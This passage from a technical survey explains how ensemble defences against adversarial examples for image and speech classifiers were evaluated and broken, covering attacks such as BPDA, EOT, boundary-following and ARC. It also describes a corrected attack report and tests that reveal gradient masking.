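In *EMPIR* (2020), Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan combined networks with different numerical precision. They expected the low-precision networks to contribute robustness and the full-precision ones accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 version has one full-precision network and two that use two bits for each activation and either two or four bits for each weight. The system returns the label that most of the three choose. They tested EMPIR on three image datasets with four attacks and reported a significant gain in robustness without a loss of accuracy.

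Tramèr and colleagues attacked the three-network ensemble with the simplest objective they could think of. They averaged the networks' probabilities for each class and ran 100 iterations of PGD against the result as a single classifier. At an L-infinity limit of 0.031, this cut the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% after 40 iterations at a limit of 0.1, so the new attack lowered accuracy further under a limit less than a third as large.

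EMPIR decides by majority vote, so averaging the networks' probabilities can favour a different class. Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.99 to the correct class and the rest to one wrong class. The wrong class wins the vote by two to one, but the average favours the correct class. If the probabilities are instead 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the correct class wins the vote but the average favours the wrong one.

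An objective that matches the vote would calculate each network's penalty separately and minimise the middle value of the three. That value reaches zero only when at least two networks rate the target as high as any other class. But its gradient comes from one network at a time, which can make the search less steady. The average probably worked because changes that fool one of these networks tend to fool the others too, so the vote and the average rarely disagree. Tramèr and colleagues knew about the mismatch and planned to refine the objective only if the simple one failed. They concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak".

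### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Tramèr and colleagues call an attack objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. An attack with an inconsistent objective can fail no matter how many iterations it runs, because even the objective's best possible value may belong to an image the defence still handles correctly.

One defence has a separate detector for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary classifier first labels the image, and the detector for that label then has to accept it. Its inventors wrote an adaptive attack that first makes the classifier mislabel the image and then raises the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Suppose the image shows a cat, the classifier now labels it a dog, and the truck detector has the highest of those scores. The attack keeps raising the truck score, although the system uses only the dog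 detector.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class in advance. Their attack made the classifier prefer that class by a small margin, then raised only that class's detector score. They ran it once for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and detectors that reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell to 11%, compared with 30% under the attack used by the defence's inventors.

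A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. Here the original objective could improve without changing the prediction, since raising all ten scores equally doesn't change which is highest. An attack aimed at one class at a time lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of iterations and restarting ten times lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The inventors had adversarially trained each detector, so these members weren't weak to begin with, and the ensemble kept some of their robustness. Even so, 37% is less than adversarial training achieves with an ordinary classifier.

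An attack can succeed with an objective that doesn't match the defence's decision rule if the attacker checks every candidate against that rule. The objective He and colleagues used against feature squeezing ignored the colour-reduced image, so a good value didn't guarantee success. The attack still worked because they calculated the full score for each candidate and discarded those the detector would have flagged.

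### Several conditions, several weights

When an objective adds up penalties for several conditions, the penalties must be sensibly balanced. If one is a thousand times larger than another, the smaller one will have almost no effect on the optimisation. In the attack on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner gave the classification and detection penalties separate constants.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Feinman's density detector on MNIST in two stages, which let them use a different constant in each. They first made an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught. Starting from that image, they then added a penalty that falls to zero once the image lies in a denser region than half of the training images. The attack worked, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes.

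Separate weights aren't always necessary. One defence for speech recognition transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Its inventors tried an attack that used the same weight for both transcripts, and it failed on some recordings even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of a faulty attack, because an attacker who can add unlimited noise should always succeed. They suspected that the shared weight was the problem, but their own attack also used a single weight and succeeded every time, at a median distortion of 46 units compared with 41 for the undefended system, on a scale of 65,536. Their attack pushed the partial transcript towards the beginning of the phrase they wanted. Pushing it towards the current full transcript would have made the two conditions conflict. They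 couldn't establish why the original attack had failed, because its code wasn't public.

The hardest case they describe is a detector by Hu and colleagues that makes two opposite checks. It adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the classifier's probabilities change too much. It also rejects the image if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. An adversarial example just across the boundary will usually fail the noise check, while one far beyond it will fail the step count. Designers of combined defences hope for pairs like this, since each check catches what the other misses.

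The inventors tested the detector with an objective that added up four terms, three of them without an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the term for fooling the classifier would swamp the rest, so they didn't use a sum at all. They made one adversarial example x′ far beyond the boundary and then looked for a suitable point on the straight line back to the original:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

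They moved closer to the boundary when an image on this line needed too many steps, and further away when noise changed its probabilities too much. If an image failed both checks, they started again with a new x′. They halved the interval each time, and this search reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without triggering the detector once. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 1%.

Because the detector has to allow clean images through, its two checks must accept images that withstand some noise and are not too far from a decision boundary. An attacker can construct an adversarial example that meets both conditions.

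### Attacking only the parts that matter

An attack can sometimes beat a complicated defence without an objective that has a term for each part. Tramèr and colleagues examined a system that runs three networks for each possible class, combines four terms into a score, averages over ten random samples and adds a detector. They found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes. An attack on that term alone cut accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector, which the attack did not target, caught only 20% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

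Tramèr and colleagues then found an even simpler way to defeat the whole CIFAR-10 system, which works from features that an ordinary network extracts from the image. They took a clean image of another class and altered the original until its features resembled those of that image. The later parts of the system then produced much the same results as for the clean image, so the classifier gave the wrong label and the detector didn't flag it. This attack always succeeded. It can cover any number of members that use the same features, including ones the attacker has never examined, but it may not work against a member that uses the pixels directly or a different network.

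A related attack shows how adding tests can weaken a detector. The detector compares an image's logits with and without random noise, and its inventors claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their logits matched those of a clean image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these when it used one type of noise, but only 10% when it combined ten types, because each test had to be less sensitive to keep the rate of false alarms the same. When they also averaged the attack over the noise, the detector caught none. They expect the attack to work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, because their logits are harder to match to those of another class.

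Other ensembles, such as one based on error-correcting codes, resist these attacks at first because their gradients are unusable. The attacker has to repair the gradients before any objective will work.

### Two versions of the conclusion

He and colleagues make a weaker claim in the workshop version of their paper than in the preprint, although the abstract is the same. In the preprint's introduction, they conclude that combining weak defences "is insufficient for defending against an adaptive attacker", even if the defences seem to work well together. In the workshop version, they say only that such a combination "does not always perform better", and that future work may find one that does. They also change the final section from saying that combining weak defences does not "significantly" improve robustness to saying that it does not "automatically" improve it.

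The workshop version also advises designers to choose defences that cover each other's weaknesses instead of combining them blindly. Feature squeezing and specialists+1 were designed with that aim, but neither withstood the attacks.

The wording became more cautious even though correcting the comparison for specialists+1 cut its gain from 81% to 6%, which strengthened the case against that ensemble. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because tests of three ensembles on small images can't rule out every other combination. The tests also don't establish how much each ensemble gained over its best part. The answer changed with the baseline for specialists+1 and with the dataset for feature squeezing, and is missing for the three detectors. But even with the largest increase over an undefended network on CIFAR-10, from 0.214 to 0.601 for feature squeezing, the attacker's changes were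 so small that the altered images still looked like the originals.

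## Ensembles that hide the gradient, and how attacks recover it

An attack objective that covers every member of an ensemble is useful only if gradient descent can improve it. Some ensembles withstand such attacks because the way they combine their members gives the optimiser no usable gradient. This gradient masking does not remove the adversarial examples, so a weak ensemble looks strong only until someone recovers a usable gradient.

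A majority vote can hide the gradient, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the outcome, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The rounding in feature squeezing has the same effect. Unstable arithmetic can also erase the gradient. For example, the sigmoid function turns any number into a value σ between 0 and 1, and its slope is σ(1 − σ). In the single-precision arithmetic that networks commonly use, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. If an ensemble picks members at random, the gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next query, which may use different members. If it returns the median or the third-highest score, the gradient comes mainly from one member at a time and jumps whenever the ranking changes.

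In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks reduced six of those seven to below 10% accuracy when used without adversarial training. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training.

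### Two repairs

For steps that have no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues proposed the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defence first processes the image with a function g, such as rounding, and then passes the result to a classifier f. The attacker finds a smooth function s that behaves much like g. He runs the real g when computing the output, but uses s when computing the gradient:

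∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(z), with z = g(x)

Here J(x) lists how much each output pixel of s changes with each input pixel. If g alters the image only slightly, s can be the identity function, which leaves every image unchanged. J then drops out, and the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the processed image.

Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.42 and 0.43 both reach the classifier as 0.4, so the true gradient is zero. But the classifier's own gradient at 0.4 may show that a brighter pixel would help the attack. The attacker therefore keeps raising the pixel, and once it passes 0.45 the classifier receives 0.5.

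Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues also found that the attack must still use the real g to compute the output. When they replaced g there too, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

For randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT. If r stands for the defence's random choices, then

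∇ₓ E[ f(x, r) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(x, r) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(x, rᵢ)

The attacker can't predict r, but can draw values r₁ to rₙ from the same distribution and average the gradients. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of n, so 100 draws give a tenth of the error of a single draw. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against MagNet's random reformers by summing their objective over 32 autoencoders of their own.

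### Error-correcting codes

In 2019 Verma and Swami proposed an ensemble modelled on the codes that protect data against transmission errors. Each class gets a codeword, a string of M zeros and ones, and each of M classifiers learns to predict one bit. One classifier might output 1 for cats, ships and frogs and 0 for everything else, while the next divides the classes differently. The system returns the class whose codeword is closest to the M outputs.

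The redundancy should force an attacker to fool several members. If the codewords for "cat" and "dog" differ in eight bits and every classifier gives a clear 0 or 1, then four wrong answers among those eight produce only a tie, so the attacker needs five. Verma and Swami also expected adversarial examples to transfer badly between classifiers that had learned different tasks. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

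Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at a perturbation limit of 0.5. An attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Verma and Swami had interpreted the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell as the limit grew.

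The cause was visible in the code. Each classifier ended in a sigmoid, and the software took a logarithm when merging the outputs, then applied a softmax. The standard attack loss then took another logarithm. This chain is numerically very unstable, and the closest-codeword rule does not require it.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm from the copy they attacked and replaced the standard loss with the Carlini–Wagner penalty. With perturbations of up to 0.031, accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started each attack from five random points, and counted a success if any iteration, not just the last, produced a wrong label. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

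Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from a programming accident. The different learning tasks may still have made the ensemble a little harder to fool than a single network, but Tramèr and colleagues don't report the distortions needed to compare the two.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a much more ambitious ensemble defence, which combines several views of an image, several layers of a network and, in its strongest form, several networks.

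The defence first shrinks a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels to copies 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, then enlarges the copies again. The network receives the original and the three coarser copies together, as an image with twelve colour channels instead of three. The defence also adds random noise, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from the small, involuntary movements of the human eye.

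The second part uses the network's inner layers, with a linear classifier predicting the class from each one. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images to fool a network's final layer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the right class. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. One network can thus supply many ensemble members that seem to fail on different inputs.

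Averaging these members would let one extreme score decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead use a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. It starts from a table with one row of logits per member and one column per class, and then

1. subtracts from each row its largest value, so that every member's favourite class has a score of 0;
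2. subtracts from each column its largest value;
3. takes the median of each column, or the third-highest value if the members are layers of one network, and returns the class with the highest result.

Suppose two members give "dog" a logit of 5 and "car" a logit of 3, while an attacker has driven the third member's logits to 0 for "dog" and 20 for "car". Averaging the logits gives "car" 8.7 and "dog" 3.3, so "car" wins. CrossMax's first step changes the members' ("dog", "car") logits to (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The second step leaves these values unchanged. The medians are then 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

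Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested CrossMax on ten ordinary networks, each easy to fool. With plain averaging, accuracy at 8/255 fell to about zero, but with CrossMax some accuracy survived even at 10/255. The order of the two subtractions mattered: at 4/255, accuracy was 22% with the order above, 0% with the order reversed and 4% with neither subtraction. CrossMax's way of combining the members' answers seemed to turn weak models into a stronger one, but these figures come from standard attacks, which can fail either because a rule is hard to fool or because its gradient is hard to follow.

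The full system, which had no adversarial training, seemed to become more robust with each stage of ensembling. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the multi-resolution network scored 41% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, in its version for random defences. Adding the layer classifiers raised this to 53%, and combining three such systems raised it to 72%, compared with 74% for the best adversarially trained model on the public leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 48%, about five points more than the leaderboard's top model.

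There were reasons to believe these numbers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had checked for gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. When they attacked the model without a distortion limit, the changes formed recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise, so the attack was clearly optimising something.

### The attack, step by step

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the model's loss around a test image and found a surface covered in spikes. When they held the random choices fixed, most of the spikes disappeared, but a dip remained where gradient descent could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many draws of the random choices also smoothed the surface, but left small local spikes.

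They trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. The larger models behind the 72% were not public, so their starting point was lower. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above it, except that PGD replaces AutoAttack:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
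| Transfer from a copy that averages | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the randomness. For the next attack, Zhang and colleagues built a surrogate model with the defender's own parameters but replaced CrossMax with a simple mean. They optimised the adversarial examples on this surrogate and submitted them unchanged to the real defence.

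Examples made against the averaging copy fooled the real defence more often than examples made directly against it, and accuracy dropped from 54.0% to 32.6%. If CrossMax really made the ensemble harder to fool, the examples made against the copy should have succeeded less often. The direct attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples.

EOT's small effect in the table may reflect the few draws used in the first version. Later tuning raised the number of draws to as many as 100 per step, increased the number of steps and added the Carlini–Wagner penalty. These changes together produced the last drop, from 27.5% to 11.3%, so the table can't show how much each contributed. A second attack used a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It started with three times the permitted distortion, reduced this to the limit before finishing, and left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

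The defence keeps about 11% accuracy under the attack. That is better than an undefended network, which normally falls to zero at this limit, but much worse than adversarial training. The attack used only techniques that were several years old.

### The error in the first attack

The first version of the attack report, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, wrongly claimed that accuracy fell almost to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255. But every round after the first measured that change from the previous round's altered image instead of from the original.

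The distortion therefore grew with each round, reaching 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four when Fort ran the code. Twenty rounds could move a pixel by 160/255, more than 60% of its range, and one of the altered images he shows is visibly noisy. He found the error in December 2024, when he couldn't reproduce the result with his own code. Zhang confirmed it by email, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. Fort published his note in January 2025.

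The corrected report, which followed in February, credits Fort with finding the bug and adds results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The figures in the table above come from this version. The correction removed the claim that the defence had no robustness but upheld the finding that the original evaluation had greatly overstated its robustness.

Fort had meanwhile run his own attack within the proper limit, on a stronger version of the model that combined all 54 layers. He gives a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 14% in the corrected report. Both figures may be right because the two models differ. If Fort's figure is close to 20%, it is also less than half of the 48% first reported.

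Fort also objects to how such tests count success, because they assume that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person sees. He shows two counterexamples: his attack made the model label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. When he showed the altered images to a lecture audience in Lausanne and offered a few classes to choose from, most people agreed with the model. He argues that if an attack also changes what people see, it is odd to call the model's answer a mistake.

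The objection is reasonable for such images, but two examples with a short list of answers can't show how common those images are. Zhang and colleagues found some of their own changes recognisable, such as dog features appearing on a cat, but not others. Also, about half of all CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly under AutoAttack but wrongly under their attack. The original figure would hold only if people misread nearly all of those images.

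### A barrage of random transforms

Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms in 2019. Before classifying an image, it applies a random selection of operations in random order and at random strengths. The operations include JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and added noise. If the defence picked five of 26 operations, there would be almost eight million possible sequences (26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22), not counting differences in strength.

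Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, describe a random transformation defence as an ensemble of infinitely many members, which share one network but see differently transformed images. The attacker optimises an example against a random sample of members and needs it to transfer to one outside the sample. The number of possible members matters less than it seems to because, as Carlini and colleagues note, an example that works on a moderate number of random draws often works on the rest too.

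Raff and colleagues had claimed robust accuracy 24 times better than earlier defences. They had used both repairs, EOT for the randomness and BPDA for operations without a gradient. For BPDA, they trained small networks to imitate the operations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and compared ways of computing the gradient at a limit of 16/255. Without an attack, both versions of the defence were right about 88% of the time. Under attack, accuracy was:

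| Gradient used for the operations | All 26 operations | The 21 with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient where one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks did worse than treating the operations as if they changed nothing. One reason is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within 11 pixels of it, while an operation such as cropping can move parts of an image 224 pixels wide much further. The networks were also trained on clean images, but during the attack they received images that other operations had already altered. Because the operations run one after another, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient. Much of a defence's score can therefore come from a masked gradient even when the test includes BPDA and EOT.

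Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They used 33 operations that all had gradients and automatically tuned the operations' settings for robustness. The defence kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under an ordinary EOT attack, but only 6.3% under their own attack.

The ordinary attack computes a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. Theirs first averages the logits,

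F(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(tᵢ(x))

where tᵢ is the i-th random sequence of operations. It then maximises the largest logit among the wrong classes in F minus the logit of the right one. With the usual loss, copies that the network classifies confidently and correctly contribute almost no gradient, while copies it already gets wrong contribute a lot. The margin on averaged logits gives every copy the same weight, so the gradient varies less from one set of draws to the next.

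Sitawarin and colleagues explain the importance of this with a standard result for well-behaved problems. After T steps with noisy gradients, the remaining error is of the order of

1/T + s/√T

where s measures how much the gradients vary. When s is large, the second term dominates, and halving it takes four times as many steps. They reduced the variation further by giving more weight to gradients that bypass some of the network's layers, and used a form of momentum that combines several memory lengths. Without momentum the attack left 51% accuracy, and with momentum but the old loss it left 23%.

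On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced accuracy to 29.9% at 8/255, so the random operations seem to add some robustness. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar figure of 29% when it calls the Barrage of Random Transforms one of the few defences that still resist tailored attacks. But in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues, two adversarially trained networks without randomness kept 45% and 47% accuracy. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy to 41%, still below both.

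AutoAttack did badly in these tests, leaving 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette and 61.1% on CIFAR-10, far more than ordinary EOT did. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this partly to AutoAttack stopping as soon as the model makes a mistake. Against a random defence, one mistake may be luck, and the model may classify the same image correctly on the next random draw.

### Choosing one network at random

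A randomised ensemble picks one of its networks for each input, so it takes no more computation to run than a single network, whereas an ensemble that averages or votes has to run all of its networks. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues trained a first network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made against the first. They got the best results by using the first network about 90% of the time. Under a PGD attack on the average loss, one such pair was 61.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.7% for the first network alone.

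*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this gain came from the attack. With two networks, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly instead of estimating it by sampling, but even the exact average can point in the wrong direction.

Suppose a defence chooses with equal probability between two classifiers whose decision boundaries are flat, have perpendicular normals, and each lie at an L2 distance of 1 from the image. The attacker may move the image by 1.2. If he follows the average gradient, he moves midway between the normals and gets only 1.2 × cos 45° = 0.85 of the way towards each boundary. He fools neither classifier, and the ensemble appears perfectly robust. If he moves straight towards either boundary, he fools that classifier and succeeds half the time. The better the defender separates the members' gradients, the more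 often the averaged attack fails where an attack on one member would work.

Searching harder for an example with a high average loss doesn't help, because the average loss is the wrong quantity to maximise. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted PGD ten times and kept the example with the highest average loss, the ensemble's measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

Their attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most. It estimates where that network's nearest decision boundary is, moves the image just far enough to cross it, and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Against the same pair, ARC left 40.7% accuracy, lower than that of the first network alone. The result was similar for five network designs and four datasets. Using the first network every time was always at least as good as mixing in the second.

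Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained so that adversarial examples rarely transferred between them. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the examples made against another, but none of those made against itself. An attacker who aimed at only one network would therefore leave the random ensemble with about 58% accuracy. PGD on the average loss lowered accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC lowered it to 14.9% by finding, for most images, a single change that fooled several networks.

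### When random choice helps

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing between two classifiers at random is better than using one. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier within the limit. Let p be the share on which he can fool either one, but no single change fools both. Random choice helps if and only if

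p > |η₁ − η₂|

The best policy is then to use each classifier half the time, which lets the attacker succeed at the rate

½ · (η₁ + η₂ − p)

Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier.

The formula follows from adding up the expected error on each input. If the defender picks each classifier with equal probability, an input has an expected error of 1 when a single change fools both classifiers. The expected error is 1/2 when the attacker can fool only one classifier, or can fool either one but not both with the same change. Inputs of this last kind make up the fraction p. The average of η₁ and η₂ counts each of them as 1 instead of 1/2, so the formula subtracts p/2.

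For example, if the attacker can fool each of two classifiers on 54% of inputs and p is 10%, his success rate falls from 54% to 49%. If p is 54%, it falls to 27%, the lowest possible value. If one classifier is easier to fool than the other, p must be larger for the ensemble to beat the stronger classifier alone. The attacker could always fool the second network of Pinot and colleagues and could fool the first on about 54% of inputs, so p would have to exceed 46%. He would then have to be unable to fool both networks together on at least 84% of the inputs on which he could fool the first.

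Dbouk and Shanbhag say that transfer makes a large p very hard to achieve in practice. They designed a training method based on the theory, and the resulting random ensembles were about as robust as adversarially trained networks and ensembles that average their members. Their advantage was that they needed less computation, since only one member runs for each input.

These results assume the attacker gets a single try. If he can resubmit the same image and the defence picks a classifier at random each time, an image that fools one of two classifiers has a 97% chance of getting through within five tries. Random selection then offers little more protection than always using the classifier the attacker can fool.

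### Tests that reveal a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a researcher distrust an attack, and Carlini and colleagues add more. Most of these results are suspicious because an attacker with more information, more steps or a larger distortion limit should never do worse.

| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Compare one-step and iterative attacks | The one-step attack succeeds more often |
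| Compare white-box attacks with transferred or gradient-free ones | The attacker with less information succeeds more often |
| Remove the distortion limit | Some images still resist |
| Raise the limit | The success rate doesn't rise |
| Try at least 100,000 random changes per image | They find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed |
| Fix the defence's random choices | The attack still fails |
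| Double the number of iterations | The success rate rises |

The last sign means that the attack hasn't converged, as happened in the original test of an ensemble trained for diversity. It can occur even if the gradient is sound.

Average success rates can hide evidence that a defence is obscuring its gradient. A gradient attack might succeed on 60% of images and a gradient-free attack on 50%. The gradient attack does better overall, as expected, but the gradient-free attack may still succeed on many images that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image.

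Gradient-free attacks are a poor check on random defences, because the randomness disturbs their measurements as well. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original evaluation of the Barrage of Random Transforms included no black-box attacks, but a failed one would have been little evidence that the defence was robust. It is more informative to fix the random choices, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

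Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a test in which the right answer is known beforehand. The researcher keeps the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example close by. An attack strong enough to judge the defence should find these planted examples. When Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the evaluation's pass rate was only 60%.

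A defence still needs such tests even if its gradient contains recognisable pictures. Robust models often produce these pictures, but so did Ensemble Everything Everywhere and an earlier defence called ME-Net, and neither withstood adaptive attacks well.

The attack also needs testing, and Carlini and colleagues advise trying any new attack on defences already known to be broken. That test wouldn't catch an attack that exceeds its distortion limit, since such an attack succeeds against any defence. For their corrected report, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished adversarial images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

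## Choosing or training members that fail differently

A defender could argue that these ensembles failed because their members were too much alike. Feature squeezing and specialists+1 were meant to combine members that complement each other, but nothing in the training tested whether one altered image would fool several of them. If shared weaknesses are the problem, the defender can train the members together and penalise the overlap, or pick them from a large pool of very different defences.

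### Different wrong answers

In ordinary ensembles, diversity means that the members make mistakes on different inputs. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, considered this definition unsuitable for deep networks. Such networks make few mistakes on their training data, so training them to make different ones would cost a lot of accuracy. Their method, Adaptive Diversity Promoting or ADP, leaves the right answer alone and makes the members differ in how they rate the wrong classes. It minimises

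Σₘ CE(fₘ, y) − α · H(f) − β · Vol²(g₁, …, g_M)

Here fₘ is the list of class probabilities from member m, and f is the ensemble's combined list. The cross-entropy CE is small when a member gives the right class y a high probability. The entropy H is large when the ensemble spreads its probability over many classes, and subtracting H means that this lowers the loss. Without the entropy term, the members could put all their probability on the right class, leaving none on the other classes to compare.

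The last term uses gₘ, which is member m's list with the right class removed and the rest scaled to length 1. Vol is the volume that these scaled lists span. With two members, Vol² equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their scaled lists. For an image of a cat, Vol² is 0 if both members divide their remaining probability equally between "dog" and "deer", and 1 if one puts all of it on "dog" and the other puts all of it on "truck".

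*Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that members with diversified predictions can still have gradients that point in similar directions. A change to an image that lowers one member's score for "cat" may therefore lower the other's too, even if the two members rank different classes second.

Tramèr and colleagues tested ADP and found no sign that its training objective would mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work. But two of the published results looked odd. At a perturbation limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was more accurate under attack than an adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%). PGD was also less effective than an almost identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

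The original evaluation had used only ten iterations, each a tenth of the distortion limit. A pixel that starts at the upper end of its permitted range needs twenty such steps to reach the lower end, so a random start could put the best adversarial example out of reach. This probably explains why starting from the original image worked better. Tramèr and colleagues took the strongest published ensemble and improved the attack step by step, at an L-infinity limit of 0.01:

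| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack added | 5% |
| Boundary-following attack repeated | 0% |

PGD starts near the original image and searches outwards. The boundary-following attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, so it can succeed where PGD gets stuck close to its starting point. The ensemble's accuracy fell to zero even at a perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

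### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised the similarity of the gradients directly. For each pair of members a and b, they calculate the cosine CS between the two loss gradients, and add the following penalty to the ordinary training loss:

GAL = log Σ exp( CS(∇Lₐ, ∇L_b) ), summed over all pairs

This gradient alignment loss is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine among the pairs and is easier to minimise by gradient descent. The method also needs an activation function other than the usual ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, which fills the gradients with zeros and leaves few nonzero values for the penalty to act on. Kariyappa and Qureshi used a version with a small slope for negative inputs.

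Geometry limits how far apart the gradients can point. If every pair among N gradients has the same cosine, that cosine can't be lower than −1/(N − 1). For five members the limit is −0.25, an angle of about 104°. With flat boundaries and equal margins, fooling three of five members at that angle would take a change 2.45 times as large as fooling one, compared with 1.73 times if the gradients were perpendicular. *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* argues that the gradient alignment loss gives weaker results and unstable training because it ignores the optimal geometric bounds.

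Kariyappa and Qureshi aimed only to stop transfer. Their attacker knows the training data and the architecture but not the parameters, and attacks a surrogate ensemble of five networks. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, the most successful of five attacks left the following accuracy:

| Training of the ensemble | No attack | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
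| Gradient alignment loss | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both methods | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Ensemble adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples made against other, already trained networks. It helped much more than separating the gradients did, but combining the two worked best. None of these figures measures how well the ensembles would resist an attacker who knows their parameters.

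### Different fragile features

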